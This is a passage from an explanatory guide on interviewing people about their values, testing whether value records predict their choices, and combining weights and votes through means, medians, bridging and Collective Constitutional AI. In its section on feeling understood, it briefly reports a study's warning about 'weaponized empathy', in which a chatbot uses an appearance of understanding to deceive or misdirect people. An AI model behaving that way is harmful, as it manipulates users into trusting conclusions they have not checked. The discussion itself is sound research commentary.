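| Before and after, compared with uninterviewed people | Interviewed people shift by at least 0.4 standard deviations more | Report both sets of ratings and revise the guide |
| Different models and guides | The share holding a value differs by more than chance would explain, and the difference recurs with new participants | Find the questions responsible and interview again |
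| Decoys | People accept more than a fifth of conflicting cards | Stop counting a "yes" as confirmation, and have people pick their card from several |
| Two weeks later | More than a quarter of people reject their card or express a conflicting value, and uninterviewed people change less | Treat the original records as provisional and use the later interviews |

An interview fails most seriously when it changes the decision. Organisers can check for this by applying their aggregation rule separately to the records from each version of the interview. If one version leads to the quarry and the other to no wind farm, they should check how often splitting the same participants at random also produces two different decisions. If it rarely does, the choice of interviewer is probably affecting the outcome, and the council shouldn't present the result as what residents value.

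Passing these checks is evidence that the procedure works for the group, but it can't show where Ruth's own value came from. An interviewer can ask her for a time before the wind farm when she acted on that value, preferably one that somebody else remembers. If she can't think of one, she may still hold the value sincerely, but the record should note that she first expressed it in the interview.

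## Testing whether the record predicts the person's decisions

Even if Ruth has held the value on her card for years, the council could misjudge how she would apply it. Someone might read "A say while it still counts" and assume she would reject any plan the company drew up alone, when she would accept one for a single small turbine. Organisers can find out how often this happens by predicting people's decisions from their records and checking the predictions.

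### How the test works

The organisers write more cases than the interview needs and hold some back. Ruth might discuss the ridge and the quarry with the interviewer, then answer a held-back case on her own. In this case, the company offers to halve the number of turbines but not to move them. A person or a language model then reads her record, without seeing her answer, and predicts what she chose.

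The share of correct predictions is hard to interpret by itself. If 90% of residents reject the offer, anyone can get 90% right without reading the records, by predicting that everyone will reject it. The organisers therefore calculate the majority baseline, which is the score from predicting that each person will answer as most other people did. People also give inconsistent answers, so the organisers ask the same questions again about two weeks later and count how often each person's two answers match.

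Suppose predictions from the records are right 68% of the time, the majority baseline is 66% and retest agreement is 80%. The records then add only 2 of the 14 points between the baseline and retest agreement. Dividing 68 by 80 gives 85%, which overstates what the records add, because the baseline scores 82.5% on the same measure without any interviews.

Even that 2-point lead may be due to chance. If 100 people each answer ten held-back cases, a 2-point lead could mean that the records correctly predicted 110 answers that the majority got wrong, and the reverse for 90. The standard error of that lead is about 1.4 points, or more if some people's answers tend to be easier to predict than others'.

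A wrong prediction doesn't prove that a record is false, because people sometimes act against values they sincerely hold. But if nobody can predict choices from the records better than the baseline does, the council has little reason to trust its own judgment about which option a card supports.

### An hour of general questions

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, ran this kind of test with 46 adults. A language model asked each person ten open questions about areas of life such as fears, coping with stress and relationships, followed by three to five adaptive follow-ups, and then wrote a summary. The participants also answered 25 dilemmas, including what to do about a friend who keeps cancelling. GPT-5 tried to predict the dilemma answers from different parts of the interview.

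| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority answer, with no model | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the ten core answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the full transcript | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with the interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

No part of the interview reliably beat either baseline, and the researchers could rule out improvements of more than about three points. The summary, the part closest to a value record, was no more useful than knowing nothing about the person.

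GPT-5 might have overlooked good evidence, so Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. For 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. GPT-5 missed a relevant passage in 4% of cases, failed to combine several passages in another 4%, and drew the wrong conclusion from a relevant passage in 7%. Claude flagged only nine cases in which a participant's answer contradicted their stated values.

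The auditor knew the right answers, which can make evidence look better or worse than it is. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second audit in which the model saw only the transcripts and the dilemmas. It found relevant evidence for 52% of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma, but it found an explicit statement about that kind of situation for only nine of them. A general value such as harmony doesn't determine whether someone would forgive the friend or stop inviting them. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time, compared with 48% for the majority answer.

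The transcripts did help GPT-5 predict personality. It made two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 in a popular personality classification. One of the guesses matched the person's own report for 33% of participants when GPT-5 had only the core answers, and for 54% when it also had the adaptive follow-ups. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews bring out people's traits rather than the policies they use to make decisions. The evidence about traits is weaker than that suggests, because the follow-ups barely improved predictions of the Big Five, a better-established set of personality traits.

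The study is small, and 36 of the participants were in their twenties. No human checked the audits, though a second model from a different company produced similar findings. The researchers also didn't retest anyone, so we don't know how much more accurate the predictions could have been. Five pairs of dilemmas posed the same trade-off in different forms, and participants took the same side in both only 33% of the time. This can't replace a retest, because the change in form may have mattered to them, but it suggests that even an excellent interview might not have raised accuracy much.

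The interviews also covered life in general, and the dilemmas came as a surprise. The results therefore count against using a general portrait of Ruth to predict her vote on a wind farm, but they don't show how well an interview about the wind farm would predict it.

### Why two-hour interviews did better

An earlier and much larger project seems to contradict this. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to hold two-hour spoken interviews with 1,052 American adults. They then gave each transcript to a language model and instructed it to answer as that person. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the original simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own.

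That is the same ratio as in the invented example, but the interviews contributed much more. A 2026 revision with a newer model includes a majority baseline of 59.3% and a two-week retest agreement of 79.5%, which leaves about 20 points to gain over the baseline.

| Information the model had | Accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
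| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Both results can be true because the studies predicted different things. Park and colleagues used the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as religion, politics, family and work. Many people have settled answers to these questions, and the interviews covered many of the same topics. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Su and colleagues wrote dilemmas in which people had to choose between reasonable actions in scenes they had never discussed.

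The advantage of interviews also disappeared when Park and colleagues tested choices with money at stake instead of opinions. Participants played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from interviews were off by 0.28 on average. Predictions from demographics were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice was off by 0.28. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they were retested. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values translate into behaviour when there are incentives. The two studies largely agree on this point.

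The extra hour probably explains little of the difference. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary reduced accuracy to 68.7%. An interview can therefore be condensed without losing much accuracy, provided it covered the right subject. But a values card is much shorter than those summaries, so organisers should test the card as well as the transcript.

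### Adaptive or fixed follow-ups

Many organisers pay for an AI interviewer because it can adapt its follow-up questions to each person's answers. To see whether this improves prediction, Su and colleagues also asked 26 of their participants four fixed follow-up questions, such as when they had broken a rule they usually follow. Accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The adaptive questions had a slight advantage in this comparison because they produced more text. But participants answered the fixed questions after the dilemmas, and having seen the dilemmas may have influenced what they wrote.

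Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking about the decision itself in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. They randomly assigned homeowners to an adaptive AI interview about windows and doors or to fixed open questions with no follow-ups. They then built a simulation of each person and used it to predict that person's reactions to real advertisements, mailers and marketing claims. Both kinds of interview led to better predictions than demographics alone, but the adaptive kind did no better than the fixed one.

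The adaptive interviews were, however, longer and deeper, and for the same budget they uncovered more customer needs than either the fixed questions or professional human interviewers. A library looking for new solutions should therefore use adaptive follow-ups. If it wants to predict how each reader would choose, it may do better to spend the time asking them about specific cases, because in the same study, adding a person's response to one similar task improved predictions of their ratings.

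### How steady people's own answers are

Predictions also fail when people change their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, people almost always gave the same answer to easy cases, but departed from their usual choice on controversial ones 12–14% of the time on average. Only 5 of 52 people were consistent on every repeated case.

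Inattention doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Their answers varied most when the two patients were nearly equal on the features the person deciding cared about. Some people may have been indifferent, and others may have found the choice hard. These close cases also reveal the most about a person's trade-offs, so organisers can't drop them just to make the results look tidier.

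Someone who picks the same patient nine times in ten will give matching answers on two occasions about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor who always names that person's usual choice will be right 90% of the time. Retest agreement is therefore a useful benchmark for a predictor's accuracy but not an upper limit. In the invented example, the true gap could be larger than 14 points, in which case the 2 points from the records would be an even smaller share of it.

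Direct choices can reveal a lot about a person. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a model to each participant's kidney decisions, and the models matched 89–91% of them. But many of the cases were easy, and every participant included had answered at least 300, far more than an interview could cover. The participants were also Prolific users with nothing at stake, and doctors or patients might decide more or less consistently.

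Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when a decision is serious, and accepting a single session when the answer is clear or the stakes are low. For the wind farm, the organisers could add the held-back cases to the interview two weeks later. If Ruth chooses the quarry the first time and no wind farm the second, they should record the choice as close instead of keeping only her latest answer.

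### Feeling understood

Asking participants for their impressions does not replace testing whether the record predicts their decisions. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people messaged a chatbot for a month. In a two-hour session, they then judged how well a language model could extract their values from the messages, answer questions as they would, and explain its reasoning. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

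The model predicted participants' answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire with only moderate accuracy. It tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Some participants noticed that it gave too much weight to topics that happened to come up in the chats, or missed cultural nuances. The study had only 20 participants and used casual messages rather than interviews, but it shows that people can feel understood by a system that gets some of their values wrong.

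Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses the appearance of understanding to deceive or misdirect people. A council can benefit from the appearance of understanding without intending to deceive anyone, because residents who are impressed by a fluent account of their values may be less inclined to check whether the council has drawn the right conclusion.

### What to change in the interview

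The interviewer should ask about the actual trade-off. Su and colleagues propose using short scenarios with the same structure as the decision, and asking what people have done rather than what they admire. Their fixed follow-up questions were a step in this direction but did not improve predictions, so they think the questions must match the decision more closely. This proposal still needs to be tested.

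In the village, the interviewer could ask Ruth to choose between two plans:

- Residents help to design the wind farm, but all eight turbines stand on the ridge.
- The company decides everything alone, but puts three turbines at the quarry.

The choice makes her weigh her wish for a say against her attachment to the ridge. The interviewer can then ask why she chose as she did and what would have reversed her choice. To learn how she has handled the same trade-off before, the interviewer could ask, "When did you last go along with something you disliked because people had consulted you properly?" In the 15-minute interview, the choice can replace the general question about what would change her mind.

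The organisers should also write about eight held-back cases before the first interview, varying the site, the number of turbines and the residents' role. As with the advance ratings, a random half of the participants can answer them before the interview. With 100 participants, eight cases produce 800 answers. If exactly one of the two predictions, the record's or the majority baseline's, is correct for a quarter of those answers, a 5-point lead in accuracy for the records is nearly three standard errors, ignoring the clustering of answers by person.

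If the records don't beat the baseline, someone should read about 20 of the wrong predictions alongside the transcripts. If the transcripts don't indicate which option the person would choose, the organisers need to ask different questions. If the evidence is in the transcript but missing from the record, they need a fuller record. Until they fix the problem, the council should rely on people's own answers to the cases instead of inferring choices from their cards.

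Even a good score doesn't justify letting a simulated participant vote. Suppose 66 of 100 residents prefer the quarry and 34 prefer the ridge. A model that predicts "quarry" for everybody is right 66% of the time, but it predicts a unanimous vote in a divided village. Real simulations can also understate how much people differ. In the survey predictions by Park and colleagues, answers based on demographics had only 70% of the standard deviation of people's real answers. Adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87%.

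Organisers can use simulated participants to test a questionnaire before real people see it. Su and colleagues advise against letting a simulation make value-laden choices without checking with the person it represents. If Ruth misses the ballot, the council should contact her or count the votes without hers.

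## Combining weights and votes across people

Once the records have passed their tests, organisers need a rule for combining them. With the library readers' scores, the winner depended on which reasonable rule was used. The same can happen with weights and votes, even when there are only two options.

### One set of weights, two winners

Ana, Ben and Cleo have to choose a new design for a dangerous road junction. Option X serves only cost and option Y serves only safety. In their interviews, each divided a total weight of 1 between cost and safety. Ana and Ben each put 0.55 on cost and 0.45 on safety, while Cleo put 0.10 on cost and 0.90 on safety. X therefore wins if the group's weight on cost is above 0.5.

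In the table, *x₁* to *xₙ* are the weights that *n* people put on cost.

| Rule | Group's weight on cost | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | None: each person votes for the option that suits their weights | 2 votes to 1 | X |
| Arithmetic mean | (*x₁* + … + *xₙ*) / *n* | 0.40 | Y |
| Normalised geometric mean | *C* / (*C* + *S*), where *C* = (*x₁* × … × *xₙ*)^(1/*n*) and *S* is the same for the safety weights | 0.35 | Y |
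| Median | The middle weight, in order of size | 0.55 | X |

Under the arithmetic mean, Cleo's strong view outweighs two mild ones. That makes sense only if a tenth of the total weight means as much to Ana as to Cleo, and we can't tell this from their answers. Everyone's weights add up to 1, so Cleo's show how much she cares about safety compared with cost, but not whether she cares more than Ana does. Someone who worries a lot about both and someone who hardly cares about either could both answer 0.55. The mean avoids Arrow's theorem, which applies to rankings, but only by relying on comparisons between people that nobody has checked. The three must also have the same sums of money and numbers of accidents in mind, because weights depend on the differences between the options, as Ruth's did.

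Groups often use the geometric mean with the analytic hierarchy process, a method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. People compare considerations in pairs and say how many times as important one is as the other. Suppose one person says cost is four times as important as safety and another says it is a quarter as important. The arithmetic mean of 4 and ¼ is about 2.1, so the group seems to find cost about twice as important. But if the interviewer had asked how important safety is compared with cost, the same answers would make safety seem about twice as important. The geometric mean is 1 either way, so the two count equally. Using it assumes that doubling a ratio means the same for everybody, which is as hard to check as the assumption behind the arithmetic mean.

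A majority vote requires no comparison between people, because each person only has to know which option they prefer. The median requires putting everyone's weights in order on one scale, but it ignores the distances between them, so Cleo could raise her weight on cost from 0.10 to 0.50 without changing the median. In this example, the median must agree with the vote, because the middle weight is above half exactly when most of the weights are. With three or more considerations, the medians may not add up to 1, in which case organisers have to rescale them.

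An organisation can also end up using an aggregation rule that nobody chose. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare pairs of answers, then pooling the comparisons into one scoring model. Freedman cites a proof that this pooling amounts to a Borda count, in which an option earns points for its place in each person's ranking, and warns that it can give minority preferences too little weight. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training a model on average preferences erases legitimate differences between groups, although developers could in principle design the pooling to preserve disagreement.

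### Exaggerating to win

Suppose Ana learns that the council will use the arithmetic mean. She wants X, so she claims a weight of 1.0 on cost. The mean rises to 0.55 and X wins. Cleo can't undo this even by claiming 0, because the mean falls only to 0.52. Cleo's honest weight was already close to 0, so she had much less room to exaggerate than Ana, whose honest weight was moderate.

The geometric mean is even easier to manipulate. If Ana claims 1.0 for cost, her weight for safety is 0. The product of the safety weights is then also 0, so cost gets all of the group's weight and Ana alone has removed safety from the decision. The usual scale for the analytic hierarchy process stops at nine to one, which limits her claim to 0.90, but that would still raise the group's weight for cost to 0.52 and make X win.

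The median stays at 0.55 whatever Ana claims above that. Nobody can bring the median closer to their true weight by misreporting it. People whose true weight is above the median can't raise it by reporting a higher weight, and reporting one below the median can only move it further from what they want.

In a group of 100, one exaggeration like Ana's moves the mean by less than half a percentage point, but a campaign that persuades 30 people to do the same moves it by 13.5 points. Coordinated groups are therefore a bigger concern for organisers than individuals are.

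However, the median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, even when they are sincere. If Cleo has to cross the junction in a wheelchair every morning, her weight of 0.90 is what the interview was meant to discover. Organisers can calculate both the mean and the median and, if they favour different options, check whose weights cause the difference. They can then ask those people about specific trade-offs. For example, someone who puts all their weight on cost should accept the cheap design even if it leads to several more deaths a year, but few people will tell an interviewer that they accept this.

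### From the median to the midpoint

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, place these averages in one family. Each rule picks the collective weight *x* that is closest to everybody's weights, and a number *p* determines how much the large distances matter. If *wᵢ* is the influence of person *i*, the rule minimises

*U_p* = (Σ *wᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *x*|^*p*)^(1/*p*).

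With *p* = 1, this gives the median, and with *p* = 2 the arithmetic mean. As *p* grows towards infinity, only the largest distance counts, and the answer becomes the midpoint between the two most extreme people. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the midpoint is 0.325, so Y wins.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian. The first label can mislead, because minimising people's total distance from a compromise differs from maximising their total benefit. At *p* = 1 the junction goes to X, but if the three people score each option by their own weights, Y totals 1.8 and X totals 1.2.

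The egalitarian rule protects the person furthest from the compromise, so people can gain influence by claiming an extreme view. Ana's exaggeration moves the midpoint from 0.325 to 0.55. Adding honest people would dilute her influence under the mean, but not under this rule. In a town of 10,000 people whose true weights range from 0.10 to 0.55, one person claiming 1.0 would change the result by the same amount.

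An example using data from 34 European countries shows how few participants can determine the result. Lera-Leri and colleagues used the share of people in each country who consider religion important as that country's weight on religiosity, and gave the rest to permissiveness. With *p* = 1 and equal influence for every country, the combined weight on religiosity was 0.504. When they weighted countries by population, it fell to 0.444, so permissiveness had the larger weight. With *p* = ∞ the result was 0.580 both times, because the formula no longer includes population. This is the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, so the other 32 countries had no effect. The researchers intended the example only to demonstrate the method, not as a finding about Europe.

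*Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) recommends a high *p* when a minority needs protection, and a low *p* when people hold similar views or a small group wants to sabotage the process. But organisers could label their critics saboteurs and pick a low *p*, which is another reason to choose the rule before the first interview. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) combines several values of *p* and reweights them, because earlier combinations were heavily biased towards *p* = 1, but someone still has to decide what balance between them is fair.

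No choice of *p* helps if people mean different things by the same value, as they can with honesty. Two people may both rank security first, for example, while one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. In this case, Abia and colleagues suggest splitting security into public and private security, or leaving it out of the combined record.

### When majorities contradict themselves

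Voting on values instead of options avoids weights, but it can produce a contradiction. Suppose three councillors agree to approve a wind farm only if it gives residents a real say and also protects the landscape. They judge the plan as follows:

| | Residents have a say | Landscape protected | Approve the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
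| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but the council is not, because majorities find that the plan meets both conditions and yet a majority rejects it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002 they proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent collective judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgements, treats all people alike and decides every question by the same rule.

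More values can widen the gap. Suppose 100 residents judge a plan against four values, and a different 20 object on each one. The plan has 80% support on every value, but 80 residents reject it because each of them objects on one value.

This matters when interviewing people about values, because the usual next step is to work out which option the group's values support. If the council settled its values first and derived the decision from them, it would approve the wind farm against the wishes of two of its three members. A direct vote would reject the wind farm, but the council could not give a reason that most of its members share. Deriving the decision from values also gives councillors a reason to misreport their views. Councillor B could block the plan by also claiming that residents have no say.

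A body that must justify its decisions and treat later cases alike has good reason to settle the values first. If the decision is a one-off and people must live with it, a vote on the options is easier to defend. The organisers should announce their method in advance and check whether the other method gives a different answer. If it does, they can use the individual judgements to see how to improve the plan. In this example, the company needs to address B's concerns about the landscape and C's about consultation.

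### Bridging between groups

Majorities can also ignore a minority that loses every vote. To address this, bridging ranks statements by their support across groups that usually disagree. A common formula multiplies together the share of people who agree in each group.

Suppose 60 residents generally favour wind power and 40 generally oppose it. They vote on two statements:

| Statement | Support among the 60 | Support among the 40 | Total support | Product |
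|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Build the turbines as soon as possible" | 95% | 10% | 61% | 0.095 |
| "Show residents two sites before asking for permission" | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.303 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second has a product more than three times as high. Multiplying the shares prevents strong support in one group from making up for near-total rejection in another, and gives the two groups equal influence despite their different sizes. Organisers who think this is unfair to the larger group can raise each share to the power of that group's proportion of residents before multiplying. The scores then become 0.39 and 0.55, so the second statement still wins.

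Bridging assumes little about how strongly people feel, because each person only agrees or disagrees, but its scores depend on how people are sorted into groups. A statement's score is the product of its support in each group, so a group that votes together against it can reduce the score almost to zero. People therefore gain a near-veto if they are counted as a separate group. The score also shrinks as the number of groups grows. Support of 70% in every group gives 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so organisers can't reuse a cut-off in a project with a different number of groups.

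### Bridging in practice: Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used bridging to write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained models to follow a written list of principles, or constitution, using a method called Constitutional AI. The project replaced the company's list with one from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe the resulting model was the first language model trained on principles that the public had written together.

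The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had read about or discussed generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers removed or rewrote duplicate, offensive, unclear or irrelevant ones, which left 275. For example, they ruled out a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because training on principles couldn't give the model that ability.

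The participants cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups, each made up of people who voted similarly, and the researchers ranked statements by the product of their support in the two groups. They took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at a product of 0.723, so a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group, and one with 85% in both would have just missed.

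That cut-off was based on the length of the existing constitution, not on a view about how much agreement is enough. It was also close to the median score of 0.70, where small errors matter, so chance probably decided whether some statements got in. Each statement received about 139 votes on average. If a third of those came from the smaller group, its support for a typical statement has a standard error of about six percentage points. (The exact split is unclear because the published group sizes add up to more than the number of participants.)

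After merging duplicates and rewording the statements as instructions, the researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. The two models were about equally good at mathematics and language tasks, and people who compared them found no reliable difference in helpfulness.

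These results show that a company can train a usable model on public principles, but they don't show that bridging was responsible, because nobody trained a third model on statements chosen by total support. Such a model might have been very similar. On the median statement, opinion was about as lopsided as an 87% to 13% vote, so bridging had few real conflicts to resolve. *C3AI* (2025) adds that nobody had investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

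*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants choose govern the model. The cut-off was stricter than majority rule, since a majority in one group could not outvote the other group. But the objection holds for minorities that don't show up as a group in the voting data. If 5% of each group strongly oppose a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.90 and easily passes. Organisers can include the people most affected by a decision, such as workers on a street that may close to cars, as a separate group in the product.

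The project also left open how to balance conflicting principles. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model, but they say these trade-offs need much more human input. At the junction, statements favouring low cost and statements favouring safety might both easily pass a bridging test, but Ana, Ben and Cleo would still have to choose between X and Y.

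### Does bridging favour vague statements?

Multiplying support across groups favors vague statements if no one checks them. "The AI should be respectful" appeals to every group because each can supply its own idea of respect. Any method that rewards popularity has this problem, but multiplying makes it worse because a specific statement that upsets one group scores much lower.

The public constitution contains many general principles, such as choosing the friendliest response. Some are more specific, though, such as adapting to people with disabilities and giving information only when the model is confident that it is valid. Groups can therefore agree on specific principles, at least when their views don't differ much to begin with. General principles can be useful too. *C3AI* summarises research in which a few broad principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants,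 although specific ones gave finer control over behaviour.

Organisers can test whether a statement is too vague by asking people about a specific case, just as they can when deciding whether to merge two cards. Suppose "Residents should have a fair say" gets 90% support in both groups, for a product of 0.81. If 85% of one group but only 20% of the other would accept a ballot on the company's own plan as a fair say, the groups agree on the words but not on what the council should do. "The company must offer two sites" might get 70% and 65%, for a product of 0.46. It scores lower, but the council can act on it. The organisers should therefore apply the bridging formula only to statements that both groups interpret in roughly the same way.

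### Which compromises people prefer

The bridging formula is a version of the *Nash product*, which economists use to study bargaining. If *u* is the benefit to a group and *b* is its share of the people, the product rule picks the option with the highest Π *u*^*b*, while the utilitarian rule picks the one with the highest Σ *bu*. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States to choose between the two without naming them. In one scenario, three equally large groups would save the following amounts, in dollars, on a medical visit:

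| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Choosing by the sum gives proposal two, and choosing by the product gives proposal three. In scenarios where the rules disagreed like this, 67–76% of answers matched the product and 11–18% matched the sum when participants saw charts of the outcomes. When they saw only numbers, the shares were 54% and 17%. One of the charts showed each proposal's total as an area, which should have helped the sum, but people still preferred the product's choice.

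Participants who saw only numbers seem to have found the task hard. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of them picked it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The answers from participants who saw charts are therefore better evidence. Proposal three is also an equal split, so people might have chosen it because they like equality. Moore and colleagues checked this by comparing the product with rules that penalise inequality or protect the worst-off group, and participants preferred the product's choices to the choices of those rules as well.

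Participants chose the "best compromise", which is not quite the same as the fairest proposal, and the word "compromise" may itself suggest giving everybody something. They were also judging gains for imaginary groups, and might feel differently about losses of their own. Still, the result counts against treating the sum as the obvious default. The choice between the two rules often won't matter. They disagreed in 0.7% to 15% of cases across three existing sets of moral judgements, and ventilation wins under both for the three library readers scored earlier.

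The rules also require different information. Adding up benefits requires a common unit, as it did with the library readers' scores. If someone entered the first group's savings in cents and the others' in dollars, proposal three would have the highest sum instead of proposal two. The product avoids this problem because multiplying all of one group's benefits by 100 leaves the order of the proposals unchanged. But the product depends on what counts as zero benefit. If the first group's benefits included an extra $100 that it would save under any proposal, proposal two would have the highest product. Organisers therefore have to agree on what each group would get without a deal before they use the product.

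### Keeping the weights separate

When people differ widely, a single set of weights may describe nobody. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let people form several agreements instead. Their software links people whose records are close enough and looks for a compromise within each cluster. They applied it to 876 residents of a Dutch municipality who had evaluated six energy policies. The strictest limit on how much anyone had to compromise produced 45 groups, many with one member, while the loosest produced one group and an intermediate limit produced eight. Becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country ranked first in one of the eight groups and last in another, a difference that a combined ranking would have hidden.

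People end up closer to their group's agreement when there are more groups, so a better fit doesn't show that eight is the right number. The researchers also based the limits on the distances between residents' records, without asking residents how far they would compromise. The municipality could use different policies in different areas, as the researchers suggest, but it has to make a single decision about whether to become the national provider.

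Multicriteria mapping, which Andy Stirling developed at the University of Sussex, goes further and doesn't merge people's weights at all. Stirling and Sue Mayer tried it in the late 1990s on the question of genetically modified crops in Britain. Each interview has four steps:

1. The participant discusses a set of options and can add others.
2. They choose their own criteria for judging the options.
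3. They give each option two scores on every criterion, one for optimistic assumptions and one for pessimistic assumptions, and explain the difference.
4. They weight the criteria, look at the resulting ranking and revise anything that seems wrong.

The analyst then compares the rankings. Design X scores 100 out of 100 on cost and 0 on safety, while Y scores 0 on cost and 100 on safety. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo add a third design, Z, which scores between 50 and 70 on both, depending on how drivers respond to it.

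| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 55 | 45 | 50–70 |
| Cleo | 10 | 90 | 50–70 |

With the mean weight of 0.40 on cost, the scores would be 40 for X, 60 for Y and 50–70 for Z, so either Y or Z could come first. The separate rankings are more informative. Z is nobody's last choice, and if it scores above 55, it is the first choice of Ana and Ben and the second choice of Cleo. The council could learn more from a month's trial with temporary barriers than from arguing about the weights. The trial won't change Cleo's first choice, since Y beats Z for her even on the most optimistic assumptions.

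Mapping is the better choice when participants use different criteria, much of the disagreement may be about facts, and the organisers have time to look for new options. It suits a few dozen long interviews better than hundreds of short ones. It is a poor choice when the group has to decide by a deadline and doesn't trust anyone to interpret the results. Somebody must still pick a design for the junction, and without an agreed rule, that person can favour Ana or Cleo and cite the same table to defend either choice.

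## Ranking values by asking which is wiser

The rules for combining weights and votes start from what people already think. In Moral Graph Elicitation, Klingefjord and colleagues also ask participants, after the interviews, to consider two values cards and judge whether someone who moved from the first to the second would have become wiser. Software builds the moral graph by recording these judgments as arrows between the cards, then ranks the cards by where the arrows lead.

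### What "wiser" means

"Wiser" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. For a given person and context, card B is wiser than card A if the person no longer needs A once they have learned to choose by B. This could be because B clarified what was really important about A or balanced A with other things that matter.

In one of the trial's scenarios, a parent asks ChatGPT how to deal with a 10-year-old who refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. Some of the resulting cards were about instilling discipline, some about igniting curiosity and some about a healthy family environment. Participants judged curiosity wiser than discipline where motivation was concerned. A parent who moved from discipline to curiosity could say that she had only ever wanted discipline to give her son a sense of achievement, and that curiosity does this better. Participants did not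 rank curiosity against a healthy family environment. The researchers call a move between those two a shift in focus, because the parent has decided that something different matters.

The definition lets a group record an improvement without first agreeing on a theory of ethics. But it describes a person who has actually moved from one value to another, and the people judging may never have done so. A father who raised three children on discipline and has no regrets still needs his discipline card, so curiosity isn't wiser for him, even though the graph's single arrow for everybody points from discipline to curiosity.

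### From stories to arrows

People who are simply asked which of two cards is wiser might pick the one they like better. The researchers therefore asked about stories, which GPT-4 wrote while the trial was running:

1. A language model describes the moral contexts in each scenario, such as advising someone in distress.
2. GPT-4 groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other.
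3. For a pair of cards, it states what both are really about, what the move clarified about the first card, and how each attentional policy changed. It turns this into a story about a person who made the move.
4. Each participant reads three stories related to their own card and says whether the person became wiser. They can answer yes, no or not sure.
5. If a majority says yes, the software draws an arrow from the first card to the second for that context.

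In the homework story, the narrator realises that curiosity can drive achievement more powerfully than discipline alone. That is a factual claim about what motivates people, and GPT-4 offered no evidence for it. A participant who says the narrator became wiser may just be taking the claim on trust.

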